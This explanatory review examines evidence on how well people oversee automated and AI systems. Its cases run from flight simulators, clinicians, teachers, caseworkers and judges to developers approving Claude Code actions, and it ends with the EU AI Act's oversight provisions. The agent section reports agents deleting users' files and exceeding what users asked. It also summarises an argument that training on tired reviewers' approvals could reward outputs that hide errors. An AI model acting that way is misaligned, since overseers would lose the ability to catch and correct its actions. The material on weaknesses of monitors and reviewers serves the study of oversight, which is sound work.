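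None of the meta-analyses compares what people believe about a system with how well it performs, so the claim that beliefs lag behind performance is an inference. The best support for it is the trend that Zehnle and colleagues found. If consumers now rate AI as about equal to humans in competence, they still underestimate it in tasks where it is right far more often, even though the equal rating looks like the end of a prejudice. The inference is rough because their average covers many products and few participants were judging medical diagnosis.

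People can also overestimate a system's ability. A hospital manager who reads "80% against 47%" may expect the same result for patients the test left out, such as those an emergency department examines and sends home, and a reviewer who shares that expectation will check too little. Microsoft next plans to test the system with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. If the researchers also asked the doctors beforehand how often they expected the system to be right, they could directly measure the gap between its expected and actual accuracy.

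## Experiments that put people in the reviewer's role

Most of the pooled experiments gave people advice and measured how well they used it. A reviewer instead lets the system do the work and has to notice when it goes wrong. Fewer experiments have tested people in this role, and some of the earliest come from aviation.

### Steady and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults operate a simple flight simulator. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks and supervised an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred every 10 minutes. When the automation caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. When it missed one, the light stayed green and participants had 10 seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key. They knew the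 automation was imperfect, but the researchers had told them to focus on the other two tasks.

For some participants, the automation caught the same number of faults in every 10-minute block: 14 of the 16 for half of them, and 9 of the 16 for the other half. For everyone else, it alternated between these two levels. At first, the two groups were about equally good at catching the faults that the automation missed. From the second block onwards, people with changing automation did significantly better, and after the fourth they were catching more than 80% of these faults. People with steady automation continued to miss many. They improved when the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, but never caught up with the other group.

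Parasuraman and colleagues based their explanation on work by Ellen Langer, one of the psychologists behind the photocopier experiment. Langer argued that people who repeatedly encounter a device in the same way form a fixed view of it early on and stop questioning it. Such a view is harder to form when the automation keeps changing.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that people watch a poor system more closely. People whose automation missed seven faults in every block and people whose automation missed two did not differ significantly in the share of those faults they caught. The groups were very small, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Still, changes in reliability had a much clearer effect than the level of reliability.

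Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people and again found that, after about 20 minutes, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than those whose automation varied. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. A county could give caseworkers time to review risk scores without other work competing for their attention, since periodically making the tool worse to keep them alert wouldn't be sensible. The experiment used 30-minute simulator sessions, so it can't show how long the benefit would last.

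Some failures are also harder to notice than others. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. They overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they did worse when they were busier. A false alarm at least draws attention to the case, but if the caseworker's tool gives a score of 3 to a child in serious danger, nothing on the screen prompts her to open the file.

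Highlighting can similarly lead people to miss problems. In a simulated air-traffic task, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found signs that people relied too much on highlighted aircraft to find possible conflicts. They were worse at noticing that the more advanced automation had failed when the highlighting failed too. Highlighted reasons beside a risk score could likewise draw a caseworker's attention away from the fact that matters.

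### Doctors and a failing AI

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound wave also came from different recordings, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

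Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have corrected 58% of its errors and accepted the other 42%. But from the second block onwards, they did worse with the AI than doctors in the experiment did without it.

Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned it without prompting, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell only from 3.40 in the first block to 3.03 in the last.

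Half the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. There was good reason to expect answering first to help. *RisCanvi*, a tool used in Catalonia to predict whether prisoners will reoffend, shows staff its assessment first and asks them only to confirm or modify it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* argues that this design probably encourages people to comply, because the system's answer becomes an anchor.

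In the last block, participants who classified the recordings before seeing the recommendation were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Judging by the published spread of scores, a gap this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but it makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

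Participants who classified before seeing the recommendation gave first answers that were about equally accurate in all four blocks. However, their confidence in these answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led these participants to question their own judgement instead of the system's.

This could have seemed reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes their errors are independent. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right 86% of the time. But if the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50%, it will be right in only 20% of their disagreements. Answering first shows her that she disagrees with the AI, but not which of them is wrong.

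She could, however, have noticed a problem by counting how often she disagreed with the AI. Under the same assumptions, she would disagree with it about 26 recordings in 100 when it was 90% accurate, 50 when it was 50% accurate, and 80 when it was always wrong. A busy doctor probably won't keep count, but software can. It may therefore be worth recording her answer before she sees the AI's, even if this doesn't improve her decisions, because the hospital can then track how often its doctors disagree with the AI.

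Schlicker and colleagues also think hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect malfunctions. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already warned against relying on clinicians to stay vigilant and proposed designs to support their vigilance.

The trial has important limits. Participants had no patient to examine, and the AI went from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 recordings. A real system might fail more gradually, or only for one group of patients, which would probably be harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatch between sound and picture makes the last block hard to interpret.

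### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list stated which of the student's five answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark. Some saw work that deserved an 8 and others work that deserved a 2. The researchers changed only who had supposedly made the mistake, telling some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an algorithmic grading system had. Each teacher then chose a mark.

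| Original mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too low | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 3 points too high | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When the mark was too low, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas et al. estimate that the AI label reduced the correction by 0.30 points, or 22% of the correction made under the "colleague" label. The simple averages differ by only 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the mark was too high, the label made no clear difference.

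Teachers left more of the error in place when the mark was too generous than when it was too harsh, no matter who had supposedly given it. A training module based on the experiment is titled *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, which could give the mistaken impression that teachers let harsh AI marks through but catch generous ones.

The experiment tests whether people will fully correct a mistake they can easily see. It doesn't show that teachers failed to notice the errors, since the list told them which answers were right. Some teachers may have thought that a fair mark should depend on more than the number of right answers. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that real grading is more ambiguous, which could make teachers defer more or judge more independently.

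Goulas and colleagues attribute the extra deference to harsh AI marks mainly to the AI's perceived ability, but their account is inconsistent. They write in one passage that the AI label was associated with higher perceived ability when the mark was harsh, but report in another that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague for both harsh and generous marks, with a smaller gap for harsh ones. Teachers also rated the grader's ability after choosing a mark, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit that choice.

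If the lower ratings are correct, doubting the AI's ability did not make teachers better at correcting it. They corrected its generous mark no better than a colleague's, and its harsh mark less well, even though they were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade students at all (an average rating of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5).

The label had a clear effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or considered themselves good with technology, but not among older teachers, those without a postgraduate degree or those less confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are uncertain, so it is too early to conclude that people who are comfortable with technology make worse reviewers.

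### Changes that miss the largest errors

Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran the experiment for *Putting a human in the loop* in 2021 with 292 people, about half of them ETH Zurich students. Participants predicted how US high school students ranked on a maths test, using recommendations from a statistical model or another person. The two sources gave almost identical recommendations, and participants knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could change it as much as they liked.

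People who could change the recommendations did so 63% of the time, and their predictions were off by an average of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't. This small loss in accuracy is less worrying for oversight than their choice of which recommendations to change.

| | Smaller errors | Errors of at least 26 percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that people changed | 64% | 60% |
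| Average size of a change, in percentiles | 11.3 | 9.6 |

Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". But participants had almost no way of knowing when to intervene, because they were given the same facts about each student as the model. A model tends to make large errors about students whose results don't fit those facts, such as one with low ambitions and a poor background who does brilliantly, and the same facts will mislead a person. A caseworker, by contrast, can phone the child's school and get information the tool doesn't have.

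Participants were more confident in the algorithm's recommendations than in the other person's (57 against 46 out of 100), even though they knew the two were equally accurate. This higher confidence made their changes to the algorithm's recommendations slightly smaller but no less frequent, and it had no clear effect on accuracy.

### What doubt does to checking

A caseworker who begins to doubt her tool might open more files, examine each one more carefully, or simply change more ratings. Researchers need to distinguish these responses, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the tool rates 1,000 cases as high or low and gets 50 wrong. At first, she opens 40% of the files. In those, she catches half of the errors and wrongly overrides 2% of the correct ratings.

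| Her response to doubt | Errors caught | Good ratings spoiled | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 8 | 48 |
| Opens 80% of the files | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| Opens 40%, but catches 75% of the errors in them and spoils only 1% of the good ratings | 15 | 4 | 39 |
| Opens 40% as before, then also rejects 5% of the ratings she would have accepted, at random | 12 | 55 | 93 |

All three responses increase the number of errors caught, including the one that nearly doubles the number of wrong decisions. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an experiment by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter found that people who were sceptical of AI caught more of its errors, and that attitudes to AI predicted missed errors better than any demographic characteristic. This is hard to interpret, because the sceptics may have checked more carefully or may have rejected more outputs of every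 kind, which would also catch more errors. Knowing how many good outputs they rejected would help to settle the question.

The flight-simulator experiments provide the best evidence that people can become more watchful without doing worse at their other tasks. People with changing automation caught more failures, and in the 1992 experiment they did the other two tasks just as well. But the researchers changed how the automation behaved, not what they told people about it. Doubt is a plausible explanation for the extra watchfulness, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

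Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Participants still gave the AI's predictions too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute chiefly to people's overconfidence in their own judgement.

The doctors had the opposite problem. They lost confidence in their first answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Both cases involve the perceived capability gap, which depends on people's beliefs about their own ability as well as the AI's. Telling the fact-checkers more about the AI's strengths might not have helped much if they mainly misjudged their own. The doctors probably needed to know that their own accuracy was steady while the AI's was falling.

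These experiments give little support to the idea that a low opinion of AI makes someone a better reviewer. But neither the experiment with teachers nor the one by Sele and Chugunova recorded how carefully people checked, so some participants may have checked more carefully and still failed to improve the result. Future experiments could record which parts of a file people open and how long they spend on each, and compare this with the correct and incorrect outputs they reject.

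### Rare errors and planted ones

Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in most useful systems. The flight automation missed at least one fault in eight, the heart-sound AI was wrong about half of the recordings, and every teacher saw a wrong mark. Researchers use high error rates because participants would otherwise see too few errors to study. If a system errs 1% of the time, someone who reviews 40 outputs has only about a one-in-three chance of seeing any error, and would have to review about 1,000 to see ten.

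The experiments may overstate how well reviewers would do at work, because people who meet frequent errors have more reason to stay alert. But participants had little time to learn a system's typical errors (half the teachers finished the whole survey in 7.2 minutes or less), and their own mistakes could not hurt anyone. A caseworker who has used her tool for a year may know where it tends to go wrong, or she may have stopped checking for errors.

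In response to the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, proposes that companies run catch trials with planted errors, measure how often reviewers catch them, and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. Neely offers no evidence that planted errors improve oversight, but there is a strong case for using them to measure it, because without them a department whose staff approve 98% of scores can't tell whether the tool is excellent or nobody is reading the files.

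Measuring how often a caseworker catches errors requires many planted errors. If she catches 6 out of 10, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83%. If she catches 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. At one planted error per 100 scores, planting 100 errors would take 10,000 scores, so most offices would have to combine the results of several people. Offices should also include scores they know are right, because otherwise a caseworker could get a perfect result by rejecting everything.

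Planted errors can be misleading if they are easier to spot than real ones. For example, a score based on a neighbour's arrest is a fairly obvious mistake, while a score that leaves out an unrecorded injury may look normal. The best source of planted errors is probably the same tool's past mistakes. These should include scores that were too low, since people in the experiment by Foroughi and colleagues were much worse at noticing what the automation had missed.

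Planted errors can also be used to keep people alert, but this makes sense only when the real errors are worth looking for. In the earlier checking example, a 15-minute check was worthwhile if the tool erred more than 3% of the time. Suppose the real rate is 5% but the caseworker believes it is 2%. Planting two errors per 100 scores could raise her estimate to about 4%, and she would start making worthwhile checks. If the real rate is 1%, planting three errors per 100 scores could also lead her to start checking, but each 15-minute check would save only 5 minutes on average.

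A reviewer who knows that some errors are planted may behave differently, and probably should. She could allow for them when judging the tool's reliability, but she would also know that somebody will notice if she misses one. The flight-simulator results suggest that planting errors on an irregular schedule might keep her more alert than a steady one would, although those experiments varied the automation's real reliability rather than planting errors.

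The office also has to make sure that no test harms a family. If it plants a false score of 3 in a live case and the caseworker accepts it, somebody must restore the real score before the case drops down the queue. Closed cases avoid this danger, but the caseworker may recognise them and check them more carefully than the rest.

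## Observation of reviewers of systems in use

It would be unethical to show caseworkers false risk scores for real children, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did this by accident. In August 2016 the county gave staff at its child-abuse hotline the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool gives each child two scores from 1 to 20, one for the risk that someone will report the child again and one for the risk that the county will remove the child from home. Staff see only the highest score for the family. The county later discovered that the tool had been reading some nonzero inputs as zero, so some of the scores staff saw were wrong.

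De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores from corrected inputs and compared them with the ones staff had seen. A removal score of 18 or more puts a "mandatory" flag on a call, and staff then need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of all flagged calls, but only 57% of those that the tool should not have flagged. (The 66% includes the wrongly flagged calls, so the difference between right and wrong flags was slightly larger than 9 points.)

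Staff did better with scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls that should have had a higher score, and about 30% of the others. Most of the investigations of calls with too low a score seem to have been worthwhile, since the county opened a case in more than half of them, compared with 15% of the other investigations in that range.

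Staff took some account of the tool. They still investigated about 45% of all calls, but among calls that deserved a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. This rise is hard to reconcile with the finding that staff investigated about the same share of these calls however low the score on the screen was. Very large scoring errors were uncommon, though, so the data may not be precise enough to reveal an effect of the score.

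Staff could correct wrong scores without knowing about the fault, because they had heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. "Wrong" here means that the tool miscalculated the score, whether or not its prediction about the child came true. Such errors are unusually easy to correct. If the tool had read every input correctly and still made a bad prediction, staff would have found less direct evidence against it in the records.

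The tool showed no explanation, not even the inputs behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think a list of inputs might have led staff to notice the zeros, or to trust the list and stop opening the original records.

A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found a slight automation bias in flagged calls, but again found that staff coped well with scores that were too low. This is the reverse of the laboratory result, in which people overlooked an automated system's misses far more often than its false alarms. The difference probably arises because hotline staff have to decide about every call, so a low score doesn't keep them from considering a child's case the way a green light can keep an operator from checking a faulty gauge. Staff also needed permission to override a high flag but not a low score.

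The staff had also learned to judge calls before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without them. This doesn't show that newer staff accept more wrong scores, but the county shouldn't assume that newer staff would have handled the fault as well as these staff did.

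### Overrides and racial disparities

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines what would have happened if Allegheny County had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, and no others. The county then sent the researchers better data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports corrected figures.

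| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff therefore prevented most of the gap that the tool would have produced by itself. But the county never let the tool decide alone, and the gap was almost the same as it had been before the county started using the tool.

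A smaller gap is also weak evidence that staff overrode the right scores. If they had reversed 30% of the tool's decisions at random, the gap would have shrunk from 17.9 points to about 7.2, because random reversals move both groups' rates towards 50%. The overrides were probably not random, since staff told Cheng and colleagues in interviews that they weighed everything they knew about a family and allowed for the tool's limitations, but the interviews can't show how many overrides were right.

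The accuracy figures don't settle this either. In the original analysis, the tool alone was correct for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was correct for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think they can say which is more accurate. The outcomes also depend partly on the decisions, since an investigation can lead to a child's removal. And staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool. A caseworker may reasonably investigate a family that needs help today, even if she doubts that the county will ever remove the child.

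In Allegheny County, the caseworker makes her own recommendation before she runs the tool, and a supervisor then sees the score and makes the final decision. Laboratory experiments found no reliable benefit from having people answer before seeing the AI's output. The county's results don't contradict those experiments, because everyone followed the same procedure, so there was no comparison group.

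Researchers disagree about whether the tool changed the racial gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant effect, while Rittenhouse (2026) found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. The field experiment *Better Together?* also found that access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations, but only among children with low scores. It suggests that a low score may lead workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, a score could make a reviewer's decisions fairer even when following the score alone would produce a wide gap.

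### Judges who overrule a risk assessment

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges who received risk scores when sentencing people. The judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But they also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, and the scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. According to Harvard School of Public Health's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), which summarises a talk by Stevenson, the judges were explicitly told that the scores were supposed to lower prison populations. In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

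These results don't show which departures were mistakes. A sentencing judge can have several aims and may give someone a short sentence for reasons unrelated to whether they will offend again. Bail decisions are a better test because the law often gives the judge only one question to answer.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. These judges may consider only whether a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that strictness or leniency alone would not make a judge look more or less accurate.

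Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court or commit another offence. The algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If only 14 of those would have done either, the judge's choices raised the rate from 17.5% to 20%. But the judge detained some of the people the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. Because the city assigns cases to judges more or less at random, Angelova and colleagues could use similar defendants who came before more lenient judges to estimate what would happen if everyone below a given score were released.

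"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than chance. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

This agrees with the pooled experiments in which adding a person to a superior AI usually made the results worse. The good results from Allegheny County don't necessarily conflict with it, because the two studies measured different things. De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff could correct a score that the tool had miscalculated, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could improve on a score that the algorithm had calculated properly. The Allegheny staff might have done just as badly if they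 had been given the same task as the judges.

Unlike the Allegheny staff, the judges also had a complete explanation of the algorithm. Their report listed every factor, such as age at first arrest and number of previous arrests. The algorithm added up points for these factors, and the judges had been trained in the scoring and could do the sum themselves. Few explanations of AI systems are this faithful. Every judge received this explanation, so the study can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but it clearly wasn't enough to make most of their overrides accurate. A judge who knows that earlier arrests raised a defendant's score still doesn't know whether that defendant will come back to court.

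The judges also had information that the algorithm didn't use, including a detailed description of the charges and, in about 10% of cases, a court officer's note of further risk factors. The best judges differed from the others in how they used this information. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants. They also had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

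To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted each group's decisions from the information available to the original algorithm. The best judges did better than the second algorithm's predictions of their decisions, so they must have made good use of information the original algorithm didn't have. The other judges did worse than its predictions of theirs, which means the extra information mostly made their decisions less consistent. In a survey, the best judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

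The less skilled judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases, and their accuracy did not improve. Similarly, people in Dietvorst's experiments gave up on a good model after seeing it make mistakes.

The findings suggest that doubting the algorithm more would not have made the weaker judges better reviewers, since they already overrode it as often as the best judges did. Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other workplaces. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. But Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

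A judge may also follow a recommendation because it offers protection from blame. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks this may be because a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice has less to fear if the release goes wrong. The theory that people want explanations partly to protect themselves from blame predicts the same behaviour, even if the judge doesn't think the algorithm is accurate.

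Overrides can widen racial gaps as well as narrow them. Fogliato and colleagues describe earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges deciding bail overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

### Doctors who dismiss medication alerts

In hospitals the roles are partly reversed, because prescribing software checks the doctor's decision and warns when a drug might interact badly with another or cause an allergic reaction. Doctors override most of these warnings. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found override rates from 49% to 96%.

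Many of these overrides are correct. An alert usually gives a reason, such as the names of the two drugs and the harm they could do together, but the doctor may know that the patient has taken both for years without trouble. The override rate doesn't show how many overrides are correct, so researchers have to ask other clinicians to review the patients' records and judge each one.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alerts matter. A doctor who reads every alert and dismisses only the 950 that don't matter has an override rate of 95%. A doctor who dismisses 95% of alerts without reading them has the same rate but misses about 47 of the 50 that matter.

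The second doctor's opinion of the software may be accurate, since most of its alerts are useless. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, people rejected a model that was better than they were. The doctor's mistake is to assume that each new alert is useless before reading it, so the false alarms lead the doctor to distrust the true ones as well. More explanation won't help much, because the doctor has stopped reading the explanations too.

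Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians accepted fewer alerts as they received more of them, especially when the alerts repeated earlier ones. Removing alerts may therefore help, even if a few important ones are lost. For example, if 50 of a hospital's 1,000 alerts were important, and the hospital switched off 750 alerts, including 5 important ones, 45 of the remaining 250 would be important. Doctors would have a much better reason to read the alerts if 18% of them were important instead of 5%.

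### Developers who approve an AI agent's actions

The newest kind of reviewer supervises AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files and running commands. Most of the evidence comes from software development. By default, an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code used to require its user's approval for each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

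In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (periods from when the agent starts working until it stops) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

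This is plausible, but the figures also fit less encouraging explanations. People who approve each action can refuse a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise with automatic approval even if people were stopping fewer bad actions overall, and nobody measured how many errors they missed. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more confident in the agent from the start, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may give it harder tasks. Some interruptions weren't corrections. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, while 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

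Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published six months later, comes closer to measuring this. It reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't measure how carefully they read the requests, so Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

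An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so also requiring their approval for every command would have added very little. People might do better if the check sent them only a few doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test that.

The flight-simulator experiments would lead us to expect this decline during a session, and the test made errors rarer than most laboratory studies do. But Anthropic was using the results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real project. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the automated check each rejected. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points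 out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Users were much more willing to object to plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for a whole task, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan describes in ordinary language what will happen to the user's own project, so it is relatively easy to judge. Some users may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different approach, not because they found an error, but they had evidently thought about it.

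A request to run a command is harder to judge, even though it shows the exact command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, including a few of the same cases, the request gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the user can't see from the request what the script contains or which files it will delete.

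Reviewers may approve more requests without trusting the system more. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when rushed. They also described agents that did more than users had asked without breaking any permission rule, which a reviewer who checks only permissions would miss.

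### Whether agents wear down their reviewers

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents not only tires users but gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires. Users have to pursue their own goals and check the agent's work at the same time, while the agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, users also lose skills they don't practise, and newcomers may never acquire them.

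Mitchell and colleagues add a step that Bainbridge didn't have to consider. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and use it to train the next version. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which will make later errors harder to notice, even if no developer intends this. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened to any agent in use.

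They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while it works. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could be a sign that people are adapting.

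The data from Anthropic support part of the argument. The testers' performance fell sharply within a single session, which looks like fatigue or habit, since skills don't fade that quickly. But neither of Anthropic's studies measured whether months of using an agent make developers worse at judging code. Mitchell and colleagues' evidence for lasting damage comes mostly from users' own accounts and from research on other tasks, such as a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI's help.

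Breaks and fewer requests should help with fatigue, but only regular practice without the agent would preserve a skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both, along with automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement, so they and Anthropic disagree less than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest catch trials with planted errors. A company could run these with the same developers in their first week and again a year later, each time at the start of a session, to find out whether they had become worse reviewers or had only been tired.

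## What oversight laws assume about the reviewer

The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands could see each request and refuse it, which is the power oversight laws usually give a reviewer. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires more for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. It places some duties on the provider, which develops the system, and others on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

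Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the main oversight provision, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, reviewers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the article calls automation bias;
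- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

### The five abilities and the evidence

The European Commission's *Article 13* sets out what providers must tell deployers about a system's limits, including how accurate it is, what could make it less accurate and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. A caseworker could use some of this to decide which scores to check. But an accuracy figure comes from past tests, so it can mislead a reviewer if the system later gets worse, as may have happened to the doctors in the heart-sound trial.

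Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They found almost nothing in the Act's drafting history to explain why the drafters included it. The drafters seem to have assumed that people who know about the bias can resist it. But research reviewed by Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

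Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will only put a warning in the manual. They argue that this wouldn't be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Their reading is sensible, but a provider could cite the words "remain aware" to argue for doing less.

A reviewer can interpret an output correctly without knowing whether it is right. A caseworker may understand exactly what a score of 17 means and still not know that it is wrong for a particular family, and experiments have found that explanations don't reliably expose such errors. It is much easier to give reviewers the power to override an output than the ability to recognize when it is wrong, but most of the bail judges who had that power made worse predictions than the algorithm.

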